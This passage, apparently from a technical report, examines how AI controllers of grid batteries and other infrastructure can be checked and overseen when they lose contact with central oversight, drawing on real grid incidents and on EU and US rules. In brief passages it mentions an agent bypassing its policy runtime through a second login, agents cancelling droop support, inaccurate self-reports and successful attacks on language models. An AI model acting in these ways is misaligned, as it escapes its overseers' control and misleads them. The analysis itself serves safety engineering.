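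None of these experiments cut the link to central oversight while a gate was screening the AI's actions. The effects of a cut are therefore inferred from the data each design needs, how quickly its model goes out of date, and who responds when the gate refuses an action.

| Check | Evidence left on site | What can go out of date | After it refuses or acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instrumented system | Its own sensors | Very little | Plant stays in its safe state until someone resets it |
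| Simplex | The local controller's sensors | The plant model behind the switching rule | Backup controller runs the plant |
| Shield | Sensors named in its rules | The simplified plant model in its rules | AI continues without the blocked action |
| Simulating gate | Readings near the site | Map of the grid, line ratings, equipment settings | Equipment stays as it was, and the alert may reach nobody |
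| Xia's gate | The site's own meter, perhaps a few others | The same, plus the predicted voltage rise | The same |

Losing the link to the control centre should affect a safety instrumented system least, since it has its own sensors and fixed limits. Its weak point is the reset, because someone has to travel to an unstaffed site before the plant can restart. IEC asks designers to allow for the same travel time when they estimate how long a repair will take. A safety function that relies on someone at the control centre responding to an alarm stops working when the link fails.

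A Simplex system should also cope well with a lost connection if the switch and the backup are on site. Damare and colleagues tested a similar layout, with the neural network on a computer off the university's campus and the switch and backup inside the simulator. A round trip took 4.3 milliseconds, so each of the AI's actions arrived one step late. The experiment didn't include a complete loss of connection. To handle that, an engineer would need to make the switch hand control to the backup when a command doesn't arrive.

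The switching rule may also no longer fit if the grid's arrangement changes. Damare and colleagues derived a different barrier formula for each of the three arrangements they tested, one connected to the main grid and two islanded. A storm that cuts communications may disconnect the site from the main grid too. The site would then need the right formula already stored and a local way to detect the change, such as checking the position of the main circuit breaker.

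A gate that simulates the whole grid loses the most when the site is cut off. If it runs at the control centre, the site can't reach it. If it runs on site, it can still read local voltages and currents, but its data on distant lines is no longer updated. In the earlier example of the power station with two lines, if one line fails at a distant substation an hour into the cut, the gate may still predict that 150 MW will divide into 75 and 75. A current sensor at the station's end of each line would reveal the failure, but no local sensor can do the same for a line further away.

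Line ratings can go out of date too, because a line can safely carry less power on a hot, still afternoon than on a cool, windy morning. A gate that keeps using the morning's ratings would make the kind of error that led Rafy's gate to accept 30.09% of unsafe actions.

Rafy didn't test an outdated map of the grid, but Xia ran a similar test in which part of the grid had moved to a different supply line while the records showed the old arrangement. The conventional gate's bad-data test detected the mismatch between readings and records, so the gate approved no unsafe requests but also rejected every safe one. Without the bad-data test, it approved 44% of unsafe requests. Both versions had a full set of readings. An isolated gate would have fewer to compare, so it would probably be worse at detecting the mismatch.

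The same cut could make the independent meters unavailable. Xia notes that reading them on demand takes minutes even in normal conditions, and a storm or power failure could also take down the meter network. With only one meter, Xia's gate approved 19% of unsafe requests under false data, instead of about 3%. That was the meter where the model predicted the largest rise, and the site's own meter may be less useful. The owner could install a few extra voltage sensors that the site can reach by cable or short-range radio, and check beforehand that they don't share a power supply, network equipment or records with the agent.

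The owner can also put an expiry time on the gate's model of the grid, like the lease on an agent's permission. For the first hour, the gate might allow any action that passes its simulation. After that, it might allow only those whose effects it can confirm with local sensors. Widening the safety margin as the model ages would be simpler, but a margin of just 1% blocked every safe request in Xia's tests.

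Refusals are harder to handle, because both Rafy and Xia rely on someone to receive them. Suppose an isolated agent makes a request every five minutes for 72 hours, and one in ten of the 864 requests is safe but close to a limit. At Xia's 22% rejection rate, about 19 of these safe requests would go to an operator who can't see them. Each time, the equipment would keep its old setting, which could drain a battery or let an island's frequency fall.

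Rafy's rule allows a refusal to go to a separately certified controller instead of a person. An owner could therefore use a Simplex-style backup as that controller and switch to it after, say, three refusals in a row. The backup should use different sensors, so that a false reading that caused the refusals doesn't affect it too.

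## Many separate controllers losing contact at once

Switching an isolated battery to its backup controller after three refusals makes sense at one site. But if a thousand batteries run the same software and a flaw in it causes the refusals, they all switch within minutes of each other, and the grid has to absorb the combined effect.

Enercon's 5,800 turbines kept running through the satellite outage of 2022 because their designers had chosen that response. Stopping when contact is lost would be a cautious design for a single turbine. If all 5,800 had been designed that way and had been producing 30% of their combined 11 GW capacity, Europe would have lost 3.3 GW almost at once.

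### One shared fault at a thousand sites

In a common-cause failure, several things fail because of the same event or flaw, such as a bad software update. In a cascade, one failure triggers the next, as when a line disconnects and its power overloads the line beside it. To tell them apart, an engineer can ask whether the other sites would still have failed if the first had kept working. They would after a bad update, but not in a cascade. Spare capacity can stop a cascade, but it doesn't keep a bad update from reaching every site.

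Take 1,000 sites that each supply 5 MW, and suppose each has a 1% chance of wrongly shutting down when it loses contact. If the faults are independent, an average of 10 sites shut down in each cut, and the grid loses 50 MW. The number varies from one cut to the next, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1 sites

or about 16 MW. The loss would reach 100 MW in only about one cut in 300.

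Now suppose that all 1,000 sites share one flaw, which has the same 1% chance of taking effect. In 99 cuts out of 100 nothing happens, and in the other one the grid loses 5,000 MW at once. The average loss is still 50 MW per cut. An engineer who tests a single site will measure a 1% failure rate either way, so a successful pilot project provides very little evidence about this risk. Engineers can detect the difference only by comparing when different sites failed.

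Grid companies in continental Europe keep a shared reserve that responds automatically to a sudden surplus or shortage. They have traditionally sized it for the worst combination of outages they expect, which ARERA (2025), the Italian energy regulator, gives as 3,000 MW in either direction. The national shares for 2025 in ENTSO-E's *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2025* (2026) add up to slightly more than that. (ENTSO-E is the association of Europe's transmission grid operators.)

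The version history of ENTSO-E's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* (2019) shows that the grid companies adopted a new calculation, based on probabilities, in December 2025. According to ENTSO-E's *35rd System Operation European Stakeholder Committee (SO ESC) Minutes* (2025), the EU's energy regulators intend it to raise the old figure of 3,000 MW, which covers the loss of two nuclear units, so that figure is best read as a minimum.

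A loss of 5,000 MW is two-thirds larger than that. It would use up the whole reserve and leave a shortage, but it would not necessarily black out the continent, because the grid can also disconnect customers automatically.

An owner can reduce the risk by using different designs at different sites. Suppose four suppliers each control 250 of the sites, and each supplier's design has an independent 1% flaw.

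| Faults at the 1,000 sites | Average loss per cut | Chance of losing more than 3,000 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Independent at every site | 50 MW | Practically zero |
| One flaw shared by all | 50 MW | 1% |
| Four designs, each with its own flaw | 50 MW | About 4 in a million |

With four designs, one flaw removes 1,250 MW and two remove 2,500 MW, so three must take effect together for the loss to exceed the reserve. However, a loss of at least 1,250 MW becomes about four times as likely as the total loss was before. Some evidence suggests that different AI models fail in different situations, since no attack that Lee and colleagues replayed defeated all four of their models. But four suppliers may still use the same weather forecast, cloud provider or fallback setting.

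A safeguard can cause many controllers to cut output at once. Suppose head office renews two-hour leases for 1,000 batteries at 6 p.m., and the links fail just afterwards. Every lease lapses at 8 p.m. If each battery was discharging at 3 MW and its fallback setting is zero output, the grid loses 3,000 MW even though no battery has failed. If head office instead gave the batteries leases of random length between one and two hours, the loss would be spread over an hour, at about 50 MW a minute.

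Three real cases show how much these shared settings matter. AI caused none of them, and the equipment involved was conventional.

### Germany's 50.2-hertz rule

Until 2011, German rules required small solar installations to disconnect if the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz. This was reasonable for one rooftop, because switching it off removed a little of the surplus power that was raising the frequency.

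Germany then installed many solar panels. The German economics ministry's page *Grid-related ancillary services* cites a study that found that about 9,000 MW of solar power could disconnect at the same instant on a sunny day. The continental reserve is fully in use when the frequency is 0.2 hertz from normal, so at 50.2 hertz the grid might have a surplus of about 3,000 MW. The disconnection rule was meant to relieve such a surplus, but removing 9,000 MW would turn it into a shortage of 6,000 MW. That is twice what the reserve can cover and could have caused a blackout.

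Buying inverters from several manufacturers would not have helped, because they all had to follow the same rule. Engineers found the problem by analysis before it caused a blackout, but correcting it was slow. The *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011) by FNN, the German forum that writes technical rules for grids, counted about 315,000 installations that needed new settings. Most would need a site visit, because remote maintenance was often possible only on much larger systems. FNN expected the work to take about three years, at 8,500 to 11,000 installations a month. It put the cost at €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €560 per installation, excluding some of the grid companies' and manufacturers' costs.

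The government ordered the change in 2012. By 2014 it was behind schedule, partly because grid companies, owners, installers and manufacturers all had to take part (pv magazine, 2014). pv Europe reports that the affected installations have since received their new settings.

FNN recommended that inverters capable of it reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose, which Clean Energy Wire describes as continuous throttling. Other inverters would still switch off, but different types would do so at different frequencies. If the 9,000 MW disconnected in nine equal steps, for example, each step would remove 1,000 MW, and the frequency would stop rising before most of the steps were needed.

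BMWi also describes a similar problem at low frequency. Wind farms, small hydroelectric plants and other generators with a combined capacity of 27,000 MW were set to disconnect if the frequency fell to 49.5 hertz, when the grid would need them most. In December 2014 the government approved a plan to change the settings at about 21,000 of these plants.

A company with 1,000 AI controllers could probably correct a setting like this overnight with a remote update. But a remote update could also spread a new mistake to every site just as fast, and a site that had lost contact would miss the correction. Updating twenty sites first and waiting a week would catch some mistakes, but not one that appears only when the frequency reaches 50.2 hertz. Engineers would also need to simulate that condition with all 1,000 sites responding together.

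### Wind farms that came back by themselves

On the evening of 4 November 2006, a grid company in northern Germany switched off a high-voltage line without properly checking that the rest of the grid could handle the loss. A second line overloaded and disconnected, others followed, and at about 22:10 the continental grid split into three areas. The *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, by UCTE, the association that then coordinated the grid, describes what happened in each area.

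The split was a cascade, but settings shared by many small generators made its effects worse. The western area lost 8,940 MW of imports, and its frequency fell to about 49 hertz in eight seconds. Small wind farms and heat-and-power plants usually had to stay connected only down to 49.5 hertz, so many dropped out. In all, about 10,900 MW of generation disconnected, more than the original shortage. To save the grid, the companies' defence systems and operators cut off about 17,000 MW of customer demand. UCTE estimates that the split alone would have required cutting about 9,000 MW.

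The north-eastern area, by contrast, had a surplus of more than 10,000 MW, and its frequency rose to about 51.4 hertz. About 6,200 MW of wind power disconnected there, which UCTE considers crucial to bringing the frequency back down to about 50.3 hertz. Disconnecting generation had made the power shortage worse on the other side of the split.

Within minutes, the north-eastern wind farms began to reconnect automatically because their local readings were back in the range their settings accepted, although the area still had too much power. Other power stations were reducing their output, but the wind farms added power faster than those stations could cut it. From 22:13 the frequency rose again, reaching 50.45 hertz at 22:28.

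The transmission operators could not command these wind farms, and most operators had no live data from them. Instead, they had to start pumps at storage plants and order other power stations to cut output. Operators rejoined the three areas after 38 minutes.

The wind farms had never had contact with the transmission operators, so they behaved like controllers during a cut. Each applied a fixed rule to its own readings, and nobody outside could correct it. The case is good evidence that such a rule can be harmless at each wind farm and still harm the grid as a whole.

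### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) identifies three large groups of generators in Spain that disconnected within about 20 seconds. They had been producing 355, 727 and 928 MW, mostly from solar and wind. The total of 2,010 MW was well below the 3,000 MW that the continental reserve covers.

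The reserve did not prevent the blackout because the first problem was voltage. Generators can hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth on the grid without doing useful work. When a generator disconnects, it stops absorbing reactive power and the voltage around it rises, which can push the next generator past its limit. Automatic systems disconnected customers but could not stop this kind of collapse, because removing demand leaves the lines more lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage further.

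The blackout was mainly a cascade. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls it the first on the continental grid in which generators disconnected in a cascade as voltage rose, and stresses that it had no single cause. Still, many generators shared some weaknesses. Many had protection settings that broke the applicable requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Spain also allowed its 400-kilovolt network to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little room before generators disconnected. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they did not respond to changes in voltage.

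An owner of 1,000 AI-run sites therefore needs to check more than whether their combined output is below 3,000 MW. If 200 of them are in one province, a shared fault removes 1,000 MW from a small part of the grid, along with any voltage control those sites were providing. The speed of the loss matters too. At the December 2025 meeting, a turbine industry representative warned that generation now sometimes disappears in steps, and that the new method for sizing the reserve leaves out such events. The chair replied that Europe should consider this when it revises the rules.

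### Coordination through the frequency

Local rules can also work together well. The solar and wind settings in Germany caused trouble because they made equipment switch off completely at a threshold. Droop control, the rule that ties a power station's output to the frequency, makes a gradual change instead. With a droop of 5%, a fall from 50 to 49.5 hertz gives

(0.5 ÷ 50) ÷ 0.05 = 0.2

so every unit with headroom, meaning unused capacity, raises its output by 20% of its rating. A 5 MW battery adds 1 MW and a 500 MW power station adds 100 MW. The 1,000 sites together add 1,000 MW, without a single message between them.

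This works because frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, and each unit's response pushes it back towards normal. As the frequency recovers, the units scale back their response. They also respond correctly if the grid splits, without having to detect the split. In the 2006 split, a battery with 5% droop and enough headroom would have raised its output by 40% of its rating at 49 hertz in the west, and lowered it by 56% at 51.4 hertz in the north-east.

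In the European system that ENTSO-E describes, the first reserves, which respond to frequency alone, typically act within 30 seconds but leave the frequency slightly off normal. Control centres then send corrections that bring it back to 50 hertz. If the data links carrying those corrections fail, the frequency stays off normal until operators correct it another way. Frequency droop control also does not regulate voltage, which differs from place to place and needs its own local control.

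An AI controller can undermine this arrangement without breaking any rule about its own site, for example by using up the headroom. If 1,000 batteries receive the same forecast of high prices and all discharge at their full 5 MW, none can add power when the frequency falls. Limiting the discharge each controller can choose to 4 MW would keep 1 MW in reserve at each battery, though the battery also needs enough stored energy to deliver it.

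The AI might also cancel the droop response. Suppose an agent wants 3 MW from its battery, and droop raises the output to 4 MW. The agent might treat the extra megawatt as an error and lower the setpoint to remove it. If all 1,000 agents do this within a minute, the grid loses 1,000 MW of support during an emergency. Engineers can prevent this by keeping droop in the local controller, where it adds to or subtracts from the agent's setpoint, and by making the agent allow for that difference when it checks the output.

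A drift monitor that hands control to fixed logic when readings look unfamiliar is useful at one site, but a frequency of 49.4 hertz would look unfamiliar at every site on the grid, so all the monitors could trip together. That is acceptable if droop control continues through the handover and the output does not jump, but dangerous if each site briefly disconnects.

The simulations of learned controllers described earlier are encouraging, but they don't show how thousands of copies of one model would behave if they lost contact during the same disturbance. Copies that respond identically can overshoot together, and a test with five copies may not reveal this. A simulation of the 1,000 sites could vary the share that run the same model and measure how far the grid frequency moves.

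### When contact returns

Restoring the links can cause a second disturbance. Suppose a power station fails at 6:10 p.m., and the control centre orders all 1,000 batteries to discharge at 5 MW each while their links are down. The network stores the orders and delivers them when the links return at 9 p.m., by which time the power station is running again. If the batteries had been idle, the grid suddenly receives 5,000 MW that it doesn't need.

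Numbering the orders would not prevent this, because the old order may still be the newest one that a battery has received. Each order also needs an expiry time, such as 6:20 p.m. It is safer if the battery first reports its output and remaining charge, and the control centre then sends an order based on current conditions.

Old plans can cause the same trouble as old orders. In normal operation, the software in European control centres is designed to hold both the frequency and the scheduled exchange of power with neighbouring countries. After the split in 2006, some of those exchanges were physically impossible. In the north-east, some of the software was switched to controlling frequency alone, either automatically or by hand. In the west, the Swiss coordinator suggested the same change to the French, Italian and Austrian operators at 22:32, 22 minutes after the split.

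A cut can also leave two controllers in charge of the same equipment, which computer engineers call split brain. Head office might lose contact with a battery's agent, assume the agent has stopped, and start a replacement that reaches the battery through another link. If the first agent is still running, one may order the battery to charge while the other orders it to discharge.

Leases can prevent an agent and its replacement from both having control if head office waits for the first agent's lease to end, plus an allowance for clock error, before it gives control to the replacement. Numbering the leases, like the versions of a stored policy, also keeps the first agent from taking control back when its link returns.

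Generators can have the same conflict without any computer network. On an island, one generator often leads by holding the frequency at exactly 50 hertz while the others follow droop. When two islands join, the combined grid has two leading generators. If their meters differ by 0.01 hertz, one generator keeps lowering its output while the other keeps raising it, until one reaches a limit. Operators therefore have to decide before joining the islands which generator will lead, and switch the other to droop.

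The sites also need to reconnect at different times. FNN's correction for newer German inverters lets them reconnect only after the frequency has fallen to 50.05 hertz and a further 60 seconds have passed. The frequency limit would have kept the north-eastern wind farms off the grid in 2006, when the frequency stayed near 50.3 hertz. But a fixed delay can still bring every site back at the same moment. If the 1,000 sites each add a random delay of up to 30 minutes, their 5,000 MW returns at about 167 MW a minute, and each site can pause if it measures the frequency rising again.

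People reconnecting equipment by hand can make the same mistake as automatic systems. In 2006, some local grid companies restored power to customers without checking with the transmission operators. Transmission operators also made several failed attempts to rejoin the three areas because each operator saw only part of the grid. UCTE recommended a shared display of the whole system, and European operators now have one, the European Awareness System. It depends on data links, so the sites still need a reconnection rule that works without it.

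## Whether advance approval counts as human oversight

When a site reconnects under a stored rule, it follows a decision that someone made when writing the rule, not at the moment of reconnection. Leases, fallback settings and independent gates also rely on decisions people made earlier. If those decisions count as human oversight, an AI controller can remain under oversight the whole time it is cut off. If they don't, the AI is unsupervised during that time, however well its engineers prepared, and there is a case for banning it from controlling equipment until contact returns.

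### Oversight before, during and after an action

The agent controlling the 10 MW battery may choose any output from 4 to 8 MW. People can oversee the agent at three different times.

| Kind of oversight | What people do | On the battery | During a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance oversight | Set limits, run tests, approve types of action | An engineer tests the agent and signs the range of 4 to 8 MW | Still works if the site stores and enforces it |
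| Live oversight | Watch the controller, veto its actions or stop it | An operator sees 8 MW and orders 5 | Stops, unless someone is on site |
| Review | Read the records, correct faults, assign responsibility | An analyst finds a bad decision and narrows the range | Waits until contact returns |

Engineers call a person "in the loop" if each action waits for their approval, and "on the loop" if they watch and can step in. Both are forms of live oversight, which a remote person can't provide while the connection is down.

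Advance oversight can replace some of what a live operator does. A policy runtime on the site enforces known limits faster than a person and without fatigue. A local trigger can stop the agent when a measurement is abnormal, provided an engineer thought to include that measurement. But if a neighbour phoned the control centre to report smoke from the building beside the battery, an operator would probably shut the battery down, even though no stored rule covers the building and none of the battery's sensors can detect the smoke.

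An advance approval for machines to resume work when a lost link returns is safe only if something first checks that the area is clear. In *The Engineer's Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026), an article for the US National Society of Professional Engineers, Steve Yates describes a 2023 accident at BHP's Goonyella Riverside coal mine in Queensland. The mine's driverless trucks lost contact with their central systems, and an excavator operator working among them lowered the bucket and left the cab. The link came back while the operator was returning to the cab, and a truck restarted and reversed into the excavator. Nobody was hurt, but the restart was dangerous because people had moved during the outage.

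Live oversight can also involve very little judgement. If one operator approves the decisions of AI controllers at fifty sites, each acting every five minutes, 600 requests arrive every hour, or one every six seconds. An engineer who spends a week testing a range of 4 to 8 MW before approving it probably exercises more judgement than that operator.

### The argument for a ban

The case against letting AI control equipment during a cut runs as follows:

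1. Nobody has shown that AI controllers act competently in unusual conditions.
2. Cuts often come with unusual conditions, such as storms and attacks.
3. While the link works, live supervision catches the AI's errors in time to prevent harm.
4. A cut therefore removes this protection when the AI is most likely to need it, so AI should not control equipment while it is cut off.

Language models are unproven in unusual conditions, and the attacks in NRT-Bench often succeeded against small ones. Narrow learned controllers have done better, and those in Hu and colleagues' simulation mostly handled wider swings in demand than they had seen in training. Showing an error rate below 0.01% on real equipment takes about 104 days of error-free decisions. Showing the same for severe storms would take almost 21 years at a site with five days of them a year. A ban that lasts until such evidence exists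 would be close to permanent unless regulators accept simulated storms.

Many losses of contact happen in ordinary conditions. NSPE points out that a communications contract promising 99.9% availability still allows 8 hours and 46 minutes of downtime a year. In February 2024, one misconfigured piece of equipment took down a US phone company's wireless network nationwide for 12 hours, which the Federal Communications Commission called a "sunny day outage". An owner could therefore let the AI continue only while local wind, voltage and frequency stay within the range engineers have tested. That rule would stop the AI in most storms but not during an attack like the one on the Polish wind farms, when the surrounding grid looked normal from the site.

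Whether supervision catches errors in time depends on how fast harm develops. The hospital never relied on the operator to catch errors with its generators, so losing contact changes little there. Losing contact matters more at the waterworks, but its stored water leaves time to send a crew, so it can more easily do without the AI.

A working connection also doesn't guarantee useful supervision. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had just thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, failed to detect that the pedestrian was underneath, and then pulled over to the kerb, dragging them more than 20 feet. NSPE notes that the robotaxi was online throughout.

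Some invented numbers show how these premises combine. Suppose an AI makes potentially harmful errors at a rate of ten a year, an operator catches nine out of ten while the link works, and the link is down for 1% of the year. The AI then makes 9.9 errors while connected, of which 0.99 get through, along with every error it makes during cuts.

| Harmful errors a year | AI continues during cuts | Ban, with a perfect fallback | Ban, with a fallback that makes 0.2 errors a year |
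|---|---|---|---|
| The AI errs at its usual rate during cuts | 1.09 | 0.99 | 1.19 |
| The AI errs ten times as often during cuts | 1.99 | 0.99 | 1.19 |

If errors are no more likely during a cut than at other times, letting the AI continue adds about 10% to the harm, and a mediocre fallback would be worse. If cuts make errors ten times as likely, continuing doubles the harm. The case for a ban therefore depends on whatever replaces the AI being safer, a premise that supporters often leave out. This is probably true for the battery, because its local controller can hold a schedule or reduce the output to zero. It would be false on an island where the AI does a job that nothing else on site can do.

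### Protection relays already act alone

Opponents of a ban can point out that for about a century protection relays have disconnected faulty lines without a person approving each disconnection, and nobody regards the relays as out of human control.

Supporters of a ban answer that a relay's logic is fixed and testable. An engineer can feed a relay a measured current, raise it past the threshold, and check that the relay trips within the required time. The North American grid standard PRC-005 sets maximum intervals between tests, such as six years for a relay that doesn't monitor itself. Another standard, PRC-004, generally gives owners 120 days after a relay opens a breaker on the main grid to work out whether it acted wrongly. Relays therefore have strong advance oversight and strong review, but no live oversight.

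An owner can also make a learned controller's behavior fixed by freezing a small model and turning off any randomness, so that the same readings always produce the same output, but testing it is much harder. Hu and colleagues' controllers had 187 inputs, and even if each input could take only two values, the number of combinations would be about 2 followed by 56 zeros. Engineers can test only a sample, which can easily miss a rare combination that causes a bad decision. Language models are even harder to test because their inputs include free text and, as CISA notes, their makers usually build in some randomness.

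Fixed logic can also fail. Germany's 50.2-hertz rule was simple, and each inverter would have passed a test of it, but the inverters together could have caused a blackout. Testing each device separately is therefore not enough.

The comparison with relays shows that people can responsibly let a machine act alone, but it supports an AI controller only as far as the approval covers what the AI can do. The engineer doesn't have to predict every choice the agent makes between 4 and 8 MW if every output in that range is acceptable and a separate device enforces the limits. If the engineer approves only the instruction "run the battery sensibly", the agent makes the important decisions, and calling that human oversight would be misleading.

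### Three positions on working without a person

In joint guidance published in 2025, CISA and eight other agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety and delay. They warn that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They want engineers to add points where a person can intervene, which they expect will keep operators in practice for emergencies. The guidance doesn't forbid such control, and it has no separate rule for AI that is cut off from oversight. But the agencies also want a conventional or manual fallback, so an owner who follows all of the advice would probably take control away from the AI when it loses contact with its supervisor.

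Some engineers want to move authority back to the site. Yates argues in an NSPE article that AI systems should be more like programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which have never needed a distant server's permission to close a valve. Yates wants enforcement and record-keeping to happen at the equipment, whether or not a person is watching. Yates, who has made a career in on-site computing, does not test such a system and says little about local rules that become outdated during a long disconnection.

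Developers such as Meyer and Larmanjat of Google Cloud put more weight on keeping the agent working. Their case is strongest for machines such as drones, which can't switch off in the air, and much weaker for a battery that can safely go to zero output. They also envisage a "trust score" that is recalculated in real time, with an agent losing its credentials at once if it misbehaves. When the site is cut off from central oversight, this would work only if software on the site calculated the score and could withdraw the credentials itself.

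All three positions include limits that work locally, but they differ on what should happen when the battery loses contact at 6 p.m. The agencies' advice points towards handing control to the local controller. Yates would let the agent continue under rules and records kept on site, and Meyer and Larmanjat would let a smaller model take over if the usual one was unreachable. For most equipment with a good conventional fallback, the agencies have the better case, since the owner loses little by handing over control.

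### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's binding rules on human oversight do not yet apply to energy and water systems. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

Many AI controllers will escape the rules even then. The law firm briefing McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains the European Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as "high-risk", the category with the strictest duties. Under the part of the Act that covers infrastructure, a system has to meet three conditions:

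- Its maker intends it as a safety component, meaning that it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm.
- It helps to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
- The organisation using it is one that a government has formally designated as a critical entity.

Systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. An owner who installs an AI controller in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without having to meet these duties.

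The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists as high-risk an AI that acts as a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network and one that looks for anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown. An AI that forecasts grid imbalances is not high-risk because it has no direct link to the harm, even though the Commission accepts that its errors could affect grid stability. The Commission also excludes a tool that finds anomalies for a human operator to check. This sounds very similar to the high-risk anomaly detector, so owners will need clearer guidance.

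These examples sort AI by its safety purpose, not by whether it moves equipment. An agent that sets the battery's output to earn money would probably count as optimisation and fall outside the category, while some advisers that control nothing fall inside it. (AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, can also be high-risk by a separate route.)

For systems that do qualify, Article 14 of the Act requires that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, including by interrupting them so that they halt in a safe state. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks and autonomy, and the maker can build some of them in, so limits approved in advance can contribute to compliance. But those limits do not enable a person to interrupt the system, and NSPE notes that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems make no exception for lost connections. Advance approval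 alone is therefore unlikely to satisfy Article 14. A staffed plant could comply with a local stop switch. At an unstaffed site, the safest reading is that the AI should give up control when the link fails, because a system that is no longer in use needs no live oversight.

Technical standards could settle the question, but the European standards bodies are still developing most of them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that these bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management.

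### North American rules and the New York inquiry

North American grid standards regulate the people and organisations that run the grid much more than the software they use. PER-003 requires certified human operators in the control rooms that run the main grid, so a company couldn't leave such a room to an AI. But it doesn't require a person to watch the controller at each battery or wind farm, and neither does EOP-008, the rule on backup control centres. NERC expects to work on AI tools over the next three years, so specific rules probably won't come soon.

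CISA recommends that owners use the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that covers all kinds of AI. The framework recommends assigning responsibility for switching off a system that no longer performs as intended. An owner could prepare for a lost connection by giving that responsibility to a person on site or a local device. NSPE finds that neither this framework nor the EU Act includes engineering guidance for places with unreliable connections. CISA and its partners say that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI may not meet the safety standards for industrial equipment.

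On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water companies to submit an inventory of their AI uses within 60 days and to disclose their AI policies. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the commission will compare those policies with accepted frameworks and that it listed "functional brittleness" among the risks that concern it. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that the companies must report twice a year and state whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI.

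The order opened an inquiry, so it provides no evidence yet about how AI behaves without supervision. The reports could provide some if the commission also asked where each system's permissions are kept, what the system does when it loses contact, and when the owner last tested that response. A utility that can't answer those questions has probably not given its AI much advance oversight.

### Records and responsibility

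After a communications cut, investigators need to work out who was responsible for what the AI did. Suppose the agent drains the battery by 11 p.m. and a nearby clinic loses its reserve supply. The owner may blame the vendor that installed the agent, and the vendor may blame the company that trained the model.

| What the records show | Who probably has the most to answer for |
|---|---|
| The agent stayed within limits that the owner had signed, and the limits were too wide | The owner |
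| The agent asked for 9 MW, and the runtime wrongly allowed it | The vendor that supplied the runtime |
| The agent used a second login that bypassed the runtime | Whoever set up and approved that login |
| The model misread correct data because of a fault its developer knew about and hadn't disclosed | The model developer |
| The vendor had recalled this version of the model before the cut | The owner if it knew, the vendor if it never told the owner |

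Contracts and national law may divide the responsibility differently, but nobody can tell these cases apart without records. CISA wants owners to log inputs and outputs, and NSPE also asks for the constraints and authority behind each decision. Each log entry for the battery should therefore also include the age of the readings, the model's instructions, the lease and limits in force, and the runtime's response. A separate meter should record what the battery did, because an agent's report of its own actions can be wrong, as the smart-home tests showed.

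The site has to save the model's original output, because investigators can't rely on running the model again to reproduce it. A language model with built-in randomness may give a different answer to the same question, and the vendor may have replaced that version by the time they investigate.

Storage is rarely a problem. If each decision takes 200 kilobytes, the 25,920 decisions in a 90-day isolation take up about 5.2 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. A recorder that overwrites entries after 30 days would lose the first 60 days of records by the end of the isolation. The EU Act requires users of high-risk systems to retain the logs they control for at least six months.

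Protecting the log is harder, because an intruder or a worried employee may want to change it. Software can add to each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry, so altering an old entry invalidates every code after it. Someone with full control of the computer could still rewrite the whole chain or delete its end. A second recorder that can add entries but not erase them helps, especially if the agent can't reach it. Staff also need to copy the logs before they reset any equipment, which the team at the smaller Polish plant didn't do.

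When contact returns, the site should send its records before it accepts a new model or policy, since an update could erase the version that made the decisions. If the model ran in a vendor's data centre and only some links failed, part of the record will be in that data centre rather than at the site. The owner needs a contract that guarantees access to it. CISA advises owners to make vendors disclose signs that their AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately.

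Records don't help if the only people who can read them have a reason to hide what they show. Cruise's systems had recorded the dragging in San Francisco, but the company left it out of its mandatory crash report to the US road safety regulator. According to NSPE, the omission led to a federal criminal charge and a $500,000 fine. An owner could avoid the temptation to withhold records, and the suspicion of having done so, by giving a regulator or an independent engineer a copy of the log as soon as the link returns.
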